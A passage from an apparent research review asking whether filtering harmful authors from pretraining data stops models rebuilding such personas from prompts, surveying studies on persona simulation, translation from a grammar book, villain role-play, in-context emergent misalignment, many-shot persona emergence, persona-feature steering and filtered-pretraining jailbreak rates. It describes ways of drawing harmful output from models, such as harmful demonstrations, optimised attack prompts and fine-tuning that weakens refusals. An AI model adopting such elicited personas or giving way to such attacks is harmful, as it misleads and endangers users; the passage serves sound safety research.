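Short descriptions also produced simulated people who were too typical. In the demographic simulations of Park and colleagues, answers varied only 70% as much as real ones, and the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Richer prompts reduced this correlation to 0.38. A short description therefore seems to produce a stereotype of the group, and more detail only partly corrects it. In these studies, only the individuals were missing from the training data. If the whole group were missing, the model would presumably have to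 base even its stereotype on other data.

### Writing like an everyday author

Survey answers show what a person thinks but not how they write. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate the style of 400 ordinary people who wrote emails, blogs, forum posts and news articles. Each prompt contained five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and the model had to write the full text from the summary. For comparison, the researchers also gave models the summary without the samples.

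They trained classifiers to recognise the authors from real texts, then counted how often the right author was among a classifier's top five guesses for the model's imitation. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model:

| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples | The author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |
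| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |

The samples clearly helped, except with news. Journalists tend to cover distinct topics, which the classifiers could recognise, so the summary was nearly enough. In a stricter test, a classifier judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. For blogs, the best model passed 21% of the time, while the classifiers were about 91% accurate on real texts.

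Wang and colleagues tried between two and ten samples, and the scores barely changed. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text lowered the scores, perhaps because a narrower selection shows less of the author's range. The number of samples may have mattered little because a couple are enough for the model to select a familiar sort of writer, and the remaining differences are too small or too irregular for it to pick up from the prompt. The study did not test this explanation.

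The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The texts come from public datasets, including emails from the energy company Enron, so some may have been in the models' training data. If so, the models failed to imitate authors whose writing they had been trained on, which would make the limitation look more general. As with the digital twins, the low scores cannot be due to a missing kind of author, because the training data included many other bloggers.

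### A language learned from a book

*Machine Translation from One Book* tested whether language models could translate to and from Kalamang, a newly documented language with almost no text online, using a grammar book in the prompt. The whole language was missing from the training data, but that data included many other languages and many books about grammar.

Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report the main results in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*. Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences they shared with a correct translation. Their best system scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang, and a human linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later model that could take in the entire book, scored 59.1.

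A grammar book contains example sentences with translations as well as explanations, so the model that seemed to have learned a language from a description of it may have learned from the examples instead. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations and gave each part to a smaller Gemini model. They used a version of the score that also takes word order into account.

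| Contents of the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples did better than explanations more than four times as long. The whole book beat the examples by 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang, but this lead shrank to 0.7 once the researchers laid out the same examples more clearly, with word-by-word notes. A prompt's score also depended closely on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in it, so the explanations may have helped mostly by mentioning Kalamang words. About 800 tokens of well-chosen examples helped more than the whole book with writing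 Kalamang, and nearly as much with reading it.

When Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with the larger GPT-4.1, the scores on the original scale were 17 with no added material in the prompt, 45 with the grammar, 57 with parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations) and 58 with both. The grammar alone helped this stronger model considerably, but it added almost nothing when the prompt already included parallel sentences.

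They then tested the model on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mostly in and around northeast Nigeria, but very little digital text. Native speakers compared the model's sentences with those of human translators, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural one. Other native speakers translated both back into English, and an English speaker compared the meanings. A score of 100 means that the judges chose the model as often as the human. On a general set of sentences, the model scored 29 for meaning and 15 for fluency when its prompt contained a dictionary and parallel sentences, and 21 and 9 when it contained a dictionary and the full grammar. The difference between the two prompts is within the margin of error, but the model scored lower for fluency than for meaning in every condition.

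A linguist with no significant prior knowledge of Kanuri did the same task with the grammar and dictionary, and scored 27 for meaning and 12 for fluency. This suggests that people also have trouble working from descriptions, perhaps because the grammar and dictionary don't contain enough of what a fluent speaker knows. Descriptions also get harder to use as they get longer. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models a formal grammar without examples, and reports that they were weaker when the grammar was larger or the script was unfamiliar.

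In the interviews, by contrast, a summary worked almost as well as the person's own words. This seems to be because the model already knows a lot about what the summary describes, such as being a full-time student. A rule for Kalamang verbs is unfamiliar, and the model has to apply it along with dozens of others while it writes each sentence. A con artist's motive is familiar to the model, as student life is, but the timing of his requests for money may be more like the Kalamang verbs. If so, sample letters should help more than instructions.

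Brief fine-tuning was also competitive. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on about 1,200 of the book's example sentences, and the training took an hour on one graphics chip. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt and well above the 26.6 that Gemini scored with the same plain sentences. In the other direction, it scored 28.6, below Gemini's 33.1.

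### Python for a model from 1930

Several research groups have trained models only on text up to a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913, and describe others, including Ranke-4B, a family of models by economic historians with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The most useful one here is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation.

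Talkie's descriptions of later times draw on its training data. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes a 2026 with steamships, railroads and penny novels. The question for reconstruction is how a model responds when a prompt supplies the missing material.

Levine and colleagues tested this with Python, a programming language from decades after the cutoff. They compared historical models of increasing scale with the modern twin of each. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and the models had 100 attempts at each short programming problem. The historical models solved some problems but did far worse than their twins, and improved only slowly with scale. Every correct answer from the historical models was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in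 the prompt. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

That one-character change does require some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, which Talkie could have learned from old books on arithmetic or ciphers and then applied in an unfamiliar notation. But it could not write a longer program of its own. This is the clearest result in this group for a whole kind of writing missing from the training data, and it favours the view that a few samples cannot replace pretraining.

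The comparison is imperfect, though, partly because Talkie's training text came from scanned pages and had many transcription errors. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Bad text could explain some of Talkie's disadvantage. But Talkie did about as well as its twin on core tests of language and number skills, which suggests that the missing code accounts for much of the gap in programming. Some later text also got past the filter, since Talkie's output includes facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. If any code got in the same way, Talkie's few programming successes would be weaker evidence.

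Python is also an unusually strict test, because one typo can break a program, while a letter can still work with many small mistakes. A closer test of persona imitation would be to describe a present-day character to Talkie and its twin and compare how they write. Levine and colleagues do not report such a test.

The researchers did, however, give Talkie one modern role, that of an AI assistant. No transcripts of conversations with AI assistants existed in 1930, so they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers derived from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then trained it further on its own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, and its rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the style of list articles on the web. The judge's judgments had apparently introduced a modern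 style that the researchers were trying to keep out. Lists are much older than 1930, though, so the model may only have learned to use a form it already knew in a new context.

Luo and colleagues guarded against this more strictly. They fine-tuned their 1913 model on 1,000 examples whose answers used only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They found the resulting assistants comparable to those other groups had trained with help from modern models. A thousand examples were apparently enough to give the model a role its pretraining text did not contain, although that text did include catechisms, courtroom questioning and other question-and-answer exchanges.

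### Modern models as Victorian authors

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test, asking modern models to write like authors from 1831 to 1930. They took 866 questions from 187 texts and avoided famous authors. To check for memorisation, they asked four models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the books, and the models got none right in 240 attempts. The individual works were therefore probably unfamiliar to the models, although nineteenth-century writing as a whole was not.

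Each question came with a short description of the author's setting, for example a history of Indian education published in 1922 by a nationalist physician. An AI judge compared the answers with passages from the period, on a scale where a genuine passage would average 90. On the tasks that required writing a passage or a line of dialogue, the best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 with the right description and 54.3 with one from another question. The right description therefore improved the score, but based on the researchers' comparison with human readers, people would prefer the higher-scoring answer only about 57% of the time when the difference is that size.

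The models were better at imitating the period than its people. A classifier placed GPT-6 Astra's answers within about four years of the target date on average. But the models exaggerated whatever seemed most different from the present. Characters said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women were implausibly pious. The demographic simulations made a similar error when they produced overly consistent political views. When Underwood and colleagues gave models a choice between their own poor answers and the real passage, reasoning models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time, so they could often recognise caricatures they had failed to avoid.

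Fine-tuning changed the style far more than prompting did. On a measure of how closely the prose resembled authentic human writing from the period, GPT-4.1 scored 11.9 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 88.4 after, while GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7 with prompting alone. The fine-tuned model's score for writing suitable passages also rose, from 44.0 to 53.8, but it became worse at making sense of a passage, and its score for filling gaps in texts fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

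Talkie's results show that a model can write poorly even when its training data covers the subject. When the researchers compared the probabilities that seven open models assigned to possible answers, Talkie's base model did best. But when models had to write the answers, the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions scored only 32.9. Its training data included the right authors, but it was poor at imitating them on request. Likewise, bad scam letters from a filtered model would tell us little about the effect of filtering if the same model trained without filtering wrote bad ones too.

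### From harmless targets to harmful ones

In these tests, prompts were best at conveying facts, opinions and the meaning of a sentence, provided the model already understood the ideas. They were worse at conveying a personal style or natural phrasing, and worst at conveying a skill the model had never practised. This supports the expectation that a con artist's skill is harder to restore than his motive. Facts about a particular scheme should also be easy to supply, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information when the prompt contained it.

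The style results may make deletion look more protective than it is. Wang and colleagues tested whether a text could pass as the work of one particular person, and Underwood and colleagues compared each answer with a real one. A fraud victim makes no such comparison, because she has probably never knowingly read a con artist's letters. The letter she receives only has to seem sincere. An imitation that no expert would attribute to a real swindler could still work very well, and could even work better without the phrases people have learned to distrust.

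Kalamang and Python are also much further from a model's other knowledge than fraud is, since a model cannot guess a Kalamang word but can guess how to flatter a lonely person in English. The results from the economic games may mislead in a similar way. The models erred towards earning as much money as possible, which made them poor at imitating ordinary participants but might make them better at imitating a swindler.

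The studies of private individuals have the opposite bias. Their models were trained on text from many people similar to each participant, while a developer who deletes con artists from the data removes the similar people too. An imprecise filter may also remove some of the sales letters and love letters that the model would need to build a substitute.

Finally, most of the models that imitated people and period authors had already been trained as assistants to be polite and refuse harmful requests. That training has little effect when a model answers a survey as a nurse, but it could easily weaken an imitation of a con artist. If it did, the poor result would reflect the assistant training and would give little evidence about whether the model could otherwise have built the persona from a prompt.

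## Personas set by prompts in models trained on unfiltered text

Ordinary assistants have learned from a great deal of text by and about villains. If one plays a villain badly, missing training data is probably not the reason, so its failures give an idea of how much assistant training alone can weaken a persona.

### Unconvincing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt described the model as an expert actor and included a character profile and a scene. A judge model started each score at 5, deducted points for each lapse in the portrayal according to its severity, and added a little for longer dialogues. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for well-meaning characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of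 the drop was between the flawed characters and the egoists.

The models had particular trouble portraying scheming. In one scene, Maeve, a cunning queen, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and its Maeve gave away valuable information for almost nothing in return. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and subtle provocations.

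Yi and colleagues blame models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. The Claude models fit this explanation, since they ranked near the top for general chat but between 10th and 16th out of 18 for playing villains. The explanation fits less well with the scores for different kinds of villain. Those whose profiles called them deceitful lost many points, but the few described as loyal lost even more, and safety training does not discourage loyalty. Models may also have had less practice with villains, who made up only 2.6% of the character portrayals in the collection behind the test. Testing base models would have helped separate these explanations, but the study tested only finished assistants.

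Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, found the same weakness in five open models. In interviews scored out of 5, characters with bad morals scored 0.05 to 0.30 points lower than characters with good ones. The researchers also found that one small model, while writing, attended much less to the motives and relationships in a character's profile than to the biography and personality, relative to the length of each part. The model may therefore have missed part of the villain's description and reverted to its usual agreeable manner, but this correlation does not establish the cause.

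*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an informal blog post, describes a simpler case in which ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 did not swear when asked to imitate a sailor or a biker, although models did swear when told to directly. Their training data surely included sailors who swear. A prompt that describes a persona can therefore fail to bring out a trait that the model has learned and could easily display.

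### What a name can do

A name is the shortest description of a character that a prompt can give. *CHARISMA* (Javadi, Róg and colleagues, 2026) built simulated people from film characters and public figures, relying on what language models had already learned about them. A follow-up, *Personality Anchoring for Social Simulation* (Javadi, Aksa and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,010 conversations between pairs of such characters. Pairs of agreeable characters reached their shared goal 62% of the time, compared with 6% for pairs of disagreeable ones. Results were consistent across repeated runs, with an agreement score of 0.89 out of 1. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites this line of work as evidence that a well-known name alone produces coherent behavior, including hostile behavior from villains.

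When the prompt contains a full profile, however, the name adds little. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced each character's name with a placeholder and left the rest of the profile unchanged. GPT-4o's score for staying in character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5, and the scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 hardly changed. This probably understates what the name contributes, because Peng and Chen did not hide the names of other characters, and a model can probably recognize Harry Potter if his friends include Ron and Hermione.

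Jun and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing characters. They compared 109 famous characters with 102 invented ones, using profiles of about 700 words with the same 38 fields. In interviews with one question at a time, famous characters scored slightly higher on all five models, by at most 0.18 points out of 5. In scenes with three characters and 18 turns, the advantage disappeared. On the three models tested with different scene lengths, famous characters did worse relative to invented ones as scenes grew from 6 turns to 24. On two open models from OpenAI, the invented characters did better. One of those models had written the stories the invented characters were drawn from, which may have made those characters unusually easy for it to play.

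The effect of a name in a prompt depends largely on what the training data contains about the person. Suppose a swindler called Henrik Dahl wrote thousands of letters, and a developer removed them all but kept the news reports of his trial. His name would still serve as shorthand for his motive and methods, but a longer prompt could supply the same information. If the developer removed the news reports too, the name would suggest a Scandinavian man and little else. The model would have to infer the rest from other people with similar names, most of whom are not swindlers.

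Either way, the user could write out a profile instead. The results for invented characters suggest that this works well when the model knows the kind of person described. But every invented character was made from familiar traits, so these tests, like those with private individuals, do not show what happens when that kind of person is entirely missing from the training data.

### Eight bad examples

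A model shown samples of a persona's conduct can extend that conduct to subjects the samples don't cover. Fine-tuning a model on examples of one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights.

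Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the effect of harmful examples depends on how they are presented. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant offering reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports, and then asked it one of 64 other questions. They also presented the same eight answers as documents for the model to consult. The model gave harmful answers to the new questions less than 1% of the time with the documents, and about 30 percentage points more often with the examples. After they excluded every question close to money, physical danger, medicine or crime, 35 remained, on subjects such as wishes and philosophy. The model still gave harmful answers to these 28.6% of the time with the financial examples.

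In another test, they changed only the presentation of the eight financial answers:

| Presentation of the eight answers | Harmful answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |
| A record of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same record, with a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |

These results resemble the distinction philosophers draw between using words and mentioning them. A model can continue in the style of a con artist's letters or treat them as documents that someone else is quoting. A quoted letter is weak evidence about who will write the next sentence. If an experimenter pasted sample letters into a filtered model's prompt as documents, the model might therefore not write a scam letter, and the way the samples were presented could be the only reason.

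The effect also varies widely between models. The gap between financial examples and documents was 10.9 points for Grok 4.1, while several other models showed no gap. The pretraining data for all of them presumably included reckless advice, so the differences more likely come from later training than from missing text.

It is not clear that the affected models adopt a persona in any strong sense. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first made it stronger. On that account, a model may give bad answers simply because the prompt seems to call for them. Examples of ordinary false beliefs, which demonstrate wrong answers but hardly depict a villain, also support this account. The researchers included them as a harmless comparison, but they produced 16.4 points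 more harmful answers than the same beliefs in documents.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, the model had to infer the character from examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared this with telling the model which character to play. They gave four open models a broad set of ordinary chat prompts, and a judge model rated how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. The average rating was 49.9 when the models were instructed to act evil, 17.5 when they were shown eight demonstrations of evil answers, and 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

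The instruction worked far better than the demonstrations, whereas for Kalamang, the newly documented language, models learned more from examples than from explanations. The difference makes sense if "evil" refers to something the models already know well. An instruction to act evil contains almost no information about how evil characters talk, so nearly everything in the answers must come from the weights. Models have much less existing knowledge to help them apply a rule about Kalamang verbs.

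The study also found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that resembled their fine-tuning data. The average correlation between evilness and distance from that data was −0.75, compared with −0.08 for the instruction and +0.43 for the demonstrations. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on insecure code does not create the kind of general evil persona that a prompt does. The figures for prompts are hard to interpret, partly because the correlation for the instruction ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The researchers also measured distance from the insecure code, which was not in the eight demonstrations, so the test does not show whether the demonstrations have less influence on prompts that resemble them less.

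### How behaviour changes with the number of examples

By 2024, some models accepted prompts long enough to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. Agarwal and colleagues found that performance on some tasks kept improving well beyond the usual handful of examples. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that long prompts can also make harmful behaviour more likely, and that the effect grows with the number of examples.

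Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how a persona emerges as examples are added to the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements. Before each question, the prompt showed up to 128 earlier questions, answered as a particular persona would answer them. Three of the personas had psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic traits, and two held nihilistic views. The model's answers changed little at first, then switched quite suddenly to the persona's, and finally levelled off.

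The researchers explain this S-shaped curve with Bayes' rule. They treat the persona as one hypothesis and everything else as another, and let the evidence from N examples grow more slowly than N itself:

log odds of the persona = log prior odds + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. A steady rise in the log odds produces a sudden change in behaviour because the probability changes fastest when the odds are near even. The fitted model predicted Llama's answers on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, shifted the curve, so the switch came after fewer or more examples. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the prior odds.

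If examples lose value in this way, rarity protects against a persona somewhat more than in the earlier con artist table, where making the con artist a thousand times rarer raised the number of letters needed from six to nine. If α is 0.5, chosen only for illustration, and γ is set so that the more common con artist still needs six letters, the rarer one needs about 14. The number of letters then grows with the square of the logarithm of the rarity, which is still slow.

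A prior weight of zero also stays at zero under this formula. But the formula assumes that the model learned the persona during pretraining, and the model in the experiments had presumably been trained on text about all of these traits. The good fit is therefore not evidence of what happens when a persona is deleted from the training data. The researchers also chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the results do not show that every persona would emerge so readily.

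Yes-or-no answers are also a limited test, because a model could answer like a psychopath by working out its normal answer and giving the opposite. To show that their account applies beyond personas, Bigelow and colleagues also used a task from Agarwal and colleagues in which a model labels financial news as positive, neutral or negative after the researchers have swapped the labels' meanings. Hardly anyone writes labels that way, so a model that learns the swap must take the rule from the prompt. A model that improves with more examples may therefore be learning something new or recognising a stored character.

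### Selecting a persona or building one

When a base model trained on unfiltered text writes a convincing scam letter, the prompt may have selected a con artist persona the model learned from real scam letters, or led the model to build one from love letters, sales letters and police reports. The training data included all of these, so we can't tell from the letter which explanation is right. Only the second implies that a model trained without scam letters could do the same.

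If a model writes pages of detailed scam letters from a one-sentence prompt, that is good evidence that its weights already stored most of what it needed, because the prompt is too short to supply the details. With a hundred letters in the prompt, the model could have copied many of its phrases and tactics from them. Even success with the short prompt does not show whether the stored material came from con artists or from people writing about them.

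Vetter and colleagues searched four open models for persona features, which are directions in a model's activations that track a kind of character. In Gemma 3 27B, raising a single feature made a well-behaved model give harmful answers 62% of the time, with no description or examples of a villain in the prompt. The feature existed before the researchers fine-tuned any models to misbehave, so in this case the intervention selected something the model already had.

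They then ran a million web documents through the models to see which ones activated these features most strongly. Prominent examples were descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites, opinion posts, and first-person accounts by victims of abuse. Much of this text describes harmful people. If such text helped create the features, a filter that removed only those people's own words might leave the features largely intact. The evidence for this is indirect, because a document can activate a feature without having contributed to it, and the researchers used a public collection of text in place of the models' undisclosed training data. Their method also tracks only existing features, so it could not detect a persona that a model builds for the first time.

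The most direct way to tell selection from construction is to compare the filtered model's curve with its twin's as the prompt grows from a short description to a hundred letters. If the twin relies on stored letters, the filtered model's curve should start to rise later or level off lower. A later rise would mean that more letters can make up for the deletion, while a lower plateau would mean that the filtered model lacks something the letters in the prompt don't supply. If the curves nearly coincide, the deleted letters were not necessary. Researchers have run few-shot tests of this kind on models pretrained without toxic text.

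Arbitrary habits offer a more specific test. Suppose a broken camera is a common excuse for missing a video call in the deleted letters but appears in no police report or novel. If the twin uses this excuse when it isn't in the prompt, and the filtered model never does, the twin is drawing on the letters. The filtered model might still invent an equally convincing excuse, so experimenters should also record whether readers find its letters convincing.

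Experimenters who cannot afford to pretrain two models could instead invent an author with a combination of habits that no real person has, such as offering condolences whenever someone mentions the weather and asking for money only in rhyme. If an ordinary model needs about as many samples to imitate this author as to imitate a con artist, it can build at least some personas from a prompt. Jun and colleagues have already invented characters, but gave them traits too ordinary to settle the question.

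Finally, researchers could look for a con artist feature in a filtered base model before showing it any letters. If they found one, and amplifying it produced letters like the twin's, the model would have built the persona during pretraining from other people's accounts of con artists. A prompt could then select that persona as it would in an ordinary model.

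## Models pretrained without toxic or harmful text

Researchers have compared filtered and unfiltered models for one broad kind of author, people who post abuse or dangerous advice online. Abuse is a useful first case because imitating it takes few facts, such as some insults and whom they hurt, and these also appear in writing that condemns abuse. If a filtered model can easily recover any persona, it should therefore be able to recover this one.

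These comparisons are harder to interpret because developers who filter pretraining data often also train the finished model to behave safely, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes for one recent model. If a filtered model then gives harmful answers, it may have reconstructed the persona missing from its pretraining data, or it may just have learned to refuse less reliably than the unfiltered model it is compared with.

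### Clean web pages with and without 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They trained one version on about 20 billion tokens of C4 alone, and the others on the same pages plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 5% to 25%. They trained every version twice, from different random starting points. The versions with 4chan posts were trained on more text in total, but this seems to have mattered little. When the researchers compared versions at the same number of training tokens, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged only from 31.2% to 32.8%.

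The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains hostile and harmless statements, and the hostile ones target 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences designed to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried several ways of making the models more polite, including a written instruction, steering, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

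| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, clean model | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean model | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
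| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The first row is a rough test of reconstruction, because a hostile prompt is a short sample of the kind of writing missing from the clean model's training data. The clean model's toxicity score was 84% of its twin's on Toxigen and 68% on Real Toxicity Prompts. Leaving out the forum lowered the scores, but the clean model still produced a good deal of text that the tool rated as toxic.

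These percentages may exaggerate how well the clean model imitated abusive posters, because harmless continuations can also score above zero. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited seven other automatic detectors in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* and found that several flagged mentions of women and transgender people disproportionately often. A rating tool with the same fault would raise the scores of harmless continuations about minorities. The scores also do not measure whether the clean model sounded like 4chan, and it may have written generic insults where its twin used the forum's slang.

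Every treatment left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one. The instruction to be respectful lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score by 20 points and the clean model's by 9. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 2.6 but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of that improvement may come from poorer writing. Weak steering is a fairer comparison because it made both models only slightly, and equally, worse at prediction, and the 4chan model still scored 20 points lower. With steering, the benefit of 4chan data peaked when it made up about 10% of the training data and then shrank.

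All these treatments push a model away from abuse, whereas someone reconstructing a persona pushes towards it. The experiment did not include an instruction to be abusive, which might also have less effect on the clean model because that model was trained on fewer examples of the contrast between abuse and courtesy.

### Why exposure made steering easier

Li and colleagues explain the steering results by how models store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

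E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

Here v(i) is a direction vector of length one, so entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. With an entanglement of 0.8, moving the network's activations one unit along a concept's direction also moves them 0.8 units along another's, so steering away from toxicity would also affect an unrelated concept.

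They tested the idea on a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 sequences in four dimensions. In general, N directions in M dimensions must overlap, and the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

With N = 12 and M = 4, this gives 0.43. In practice, the sequences had an entanglement of about 0.8. Sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of them. If abuse behaves like these sequences, a model trained on little of it will store it in a direction shared with other concepts.

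The evidence from the larger models is weaker. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to tell toxic text from harmless text. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan were more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, but only by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The difference was clearer among the most accurate probes, which matter most because steering acts on the parts of the network where they are located. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the model with 4chan.

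So the clean model also had a fairly usable toxicity direction. This is close to finding a con artist feature in a filtered model before showing it any letters. But a probe can succeed even if the model only recognises abuse, just as someone who has read only police reports may recognise a scam. The researchers would have had to steer the clean model towards toxicity and compare the results with its twin's to find out whether it could also write abuse. If its toxicity direction is more entangled, such steering might produce more garbled or irrelevant text, so the entanglement that makes a filtered model harder to correct could also make it harder to turn toxic.

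Li and colleagues tried to draw out harmful behaviour with prompts that an automatic search had optimised against each model. The prompts worked on 80% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering against toxicity, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. Either difference could be due to chance with only 200 requests. The similar success rates are also weak evidence that the clean model rebuilt a persona, because the requests covered harmful behaviour in general, and leaving out 4chan does not remove the information about crime on other web pages.

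### Training only on the safest text

For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered much more strictly. They scored web documents from 0 (safe for everyone, including children) to 5 (highly unsafe) and pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on documents that scored 0. Under their rules, mild swearing or a reference to alcohol is enough for a score of 1, and a brief mention of a crime can be enough for a 3. A filter like this would remove the con artist's letters, along with the police reports, the victims' accounts and most crime novels.

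They then tried adding material back. First they had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe documents as lessons, podcasts or conversations between a parent and a child, with explanations of why the subject is sensitive. Next they turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Finally they rewrote those dialogues as articles about ethics.

After pretraining, the researchers trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and all the models then rarely complied with such requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often, so the researchers next fine-tuned each model on school math problems and measured the attack success rate again.

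| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten unsafe documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Strict filtering thus seems to have made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The five-point rise could partly reflect chance, since two pretraining runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. But there is no sign of the large improvement one would expect if deleting harmful text made a model unable to produce it.

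This experiment tests learned refusal at least as much as reconstruction. The mathematics problems contained no harmful writing, so they could not have taught the filtered model anything about the authors it had missed. They changed how reliably the models refused, so the filtered model's higher score suggests that its refusals were more fragile. The model could also write answers that a judge counted as harmful, but the judge did not assess whether they were as skilful as the unfiltered model's.

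The model trained with rewritten documents is closest to the con artist's case, because its training data lacked the harmful authors' own words but kept information about their subjects. It complied less often than the unfiltered model. This is encouraging for deletion, but the rewritten documents repeatedly explained why the harm was wrong, which may be what helped, and ordinary police reports about fraud don't do that. The refusal dialogues also brought back a little of the deleted writing, since each contains a request from someone who wants to do harm.

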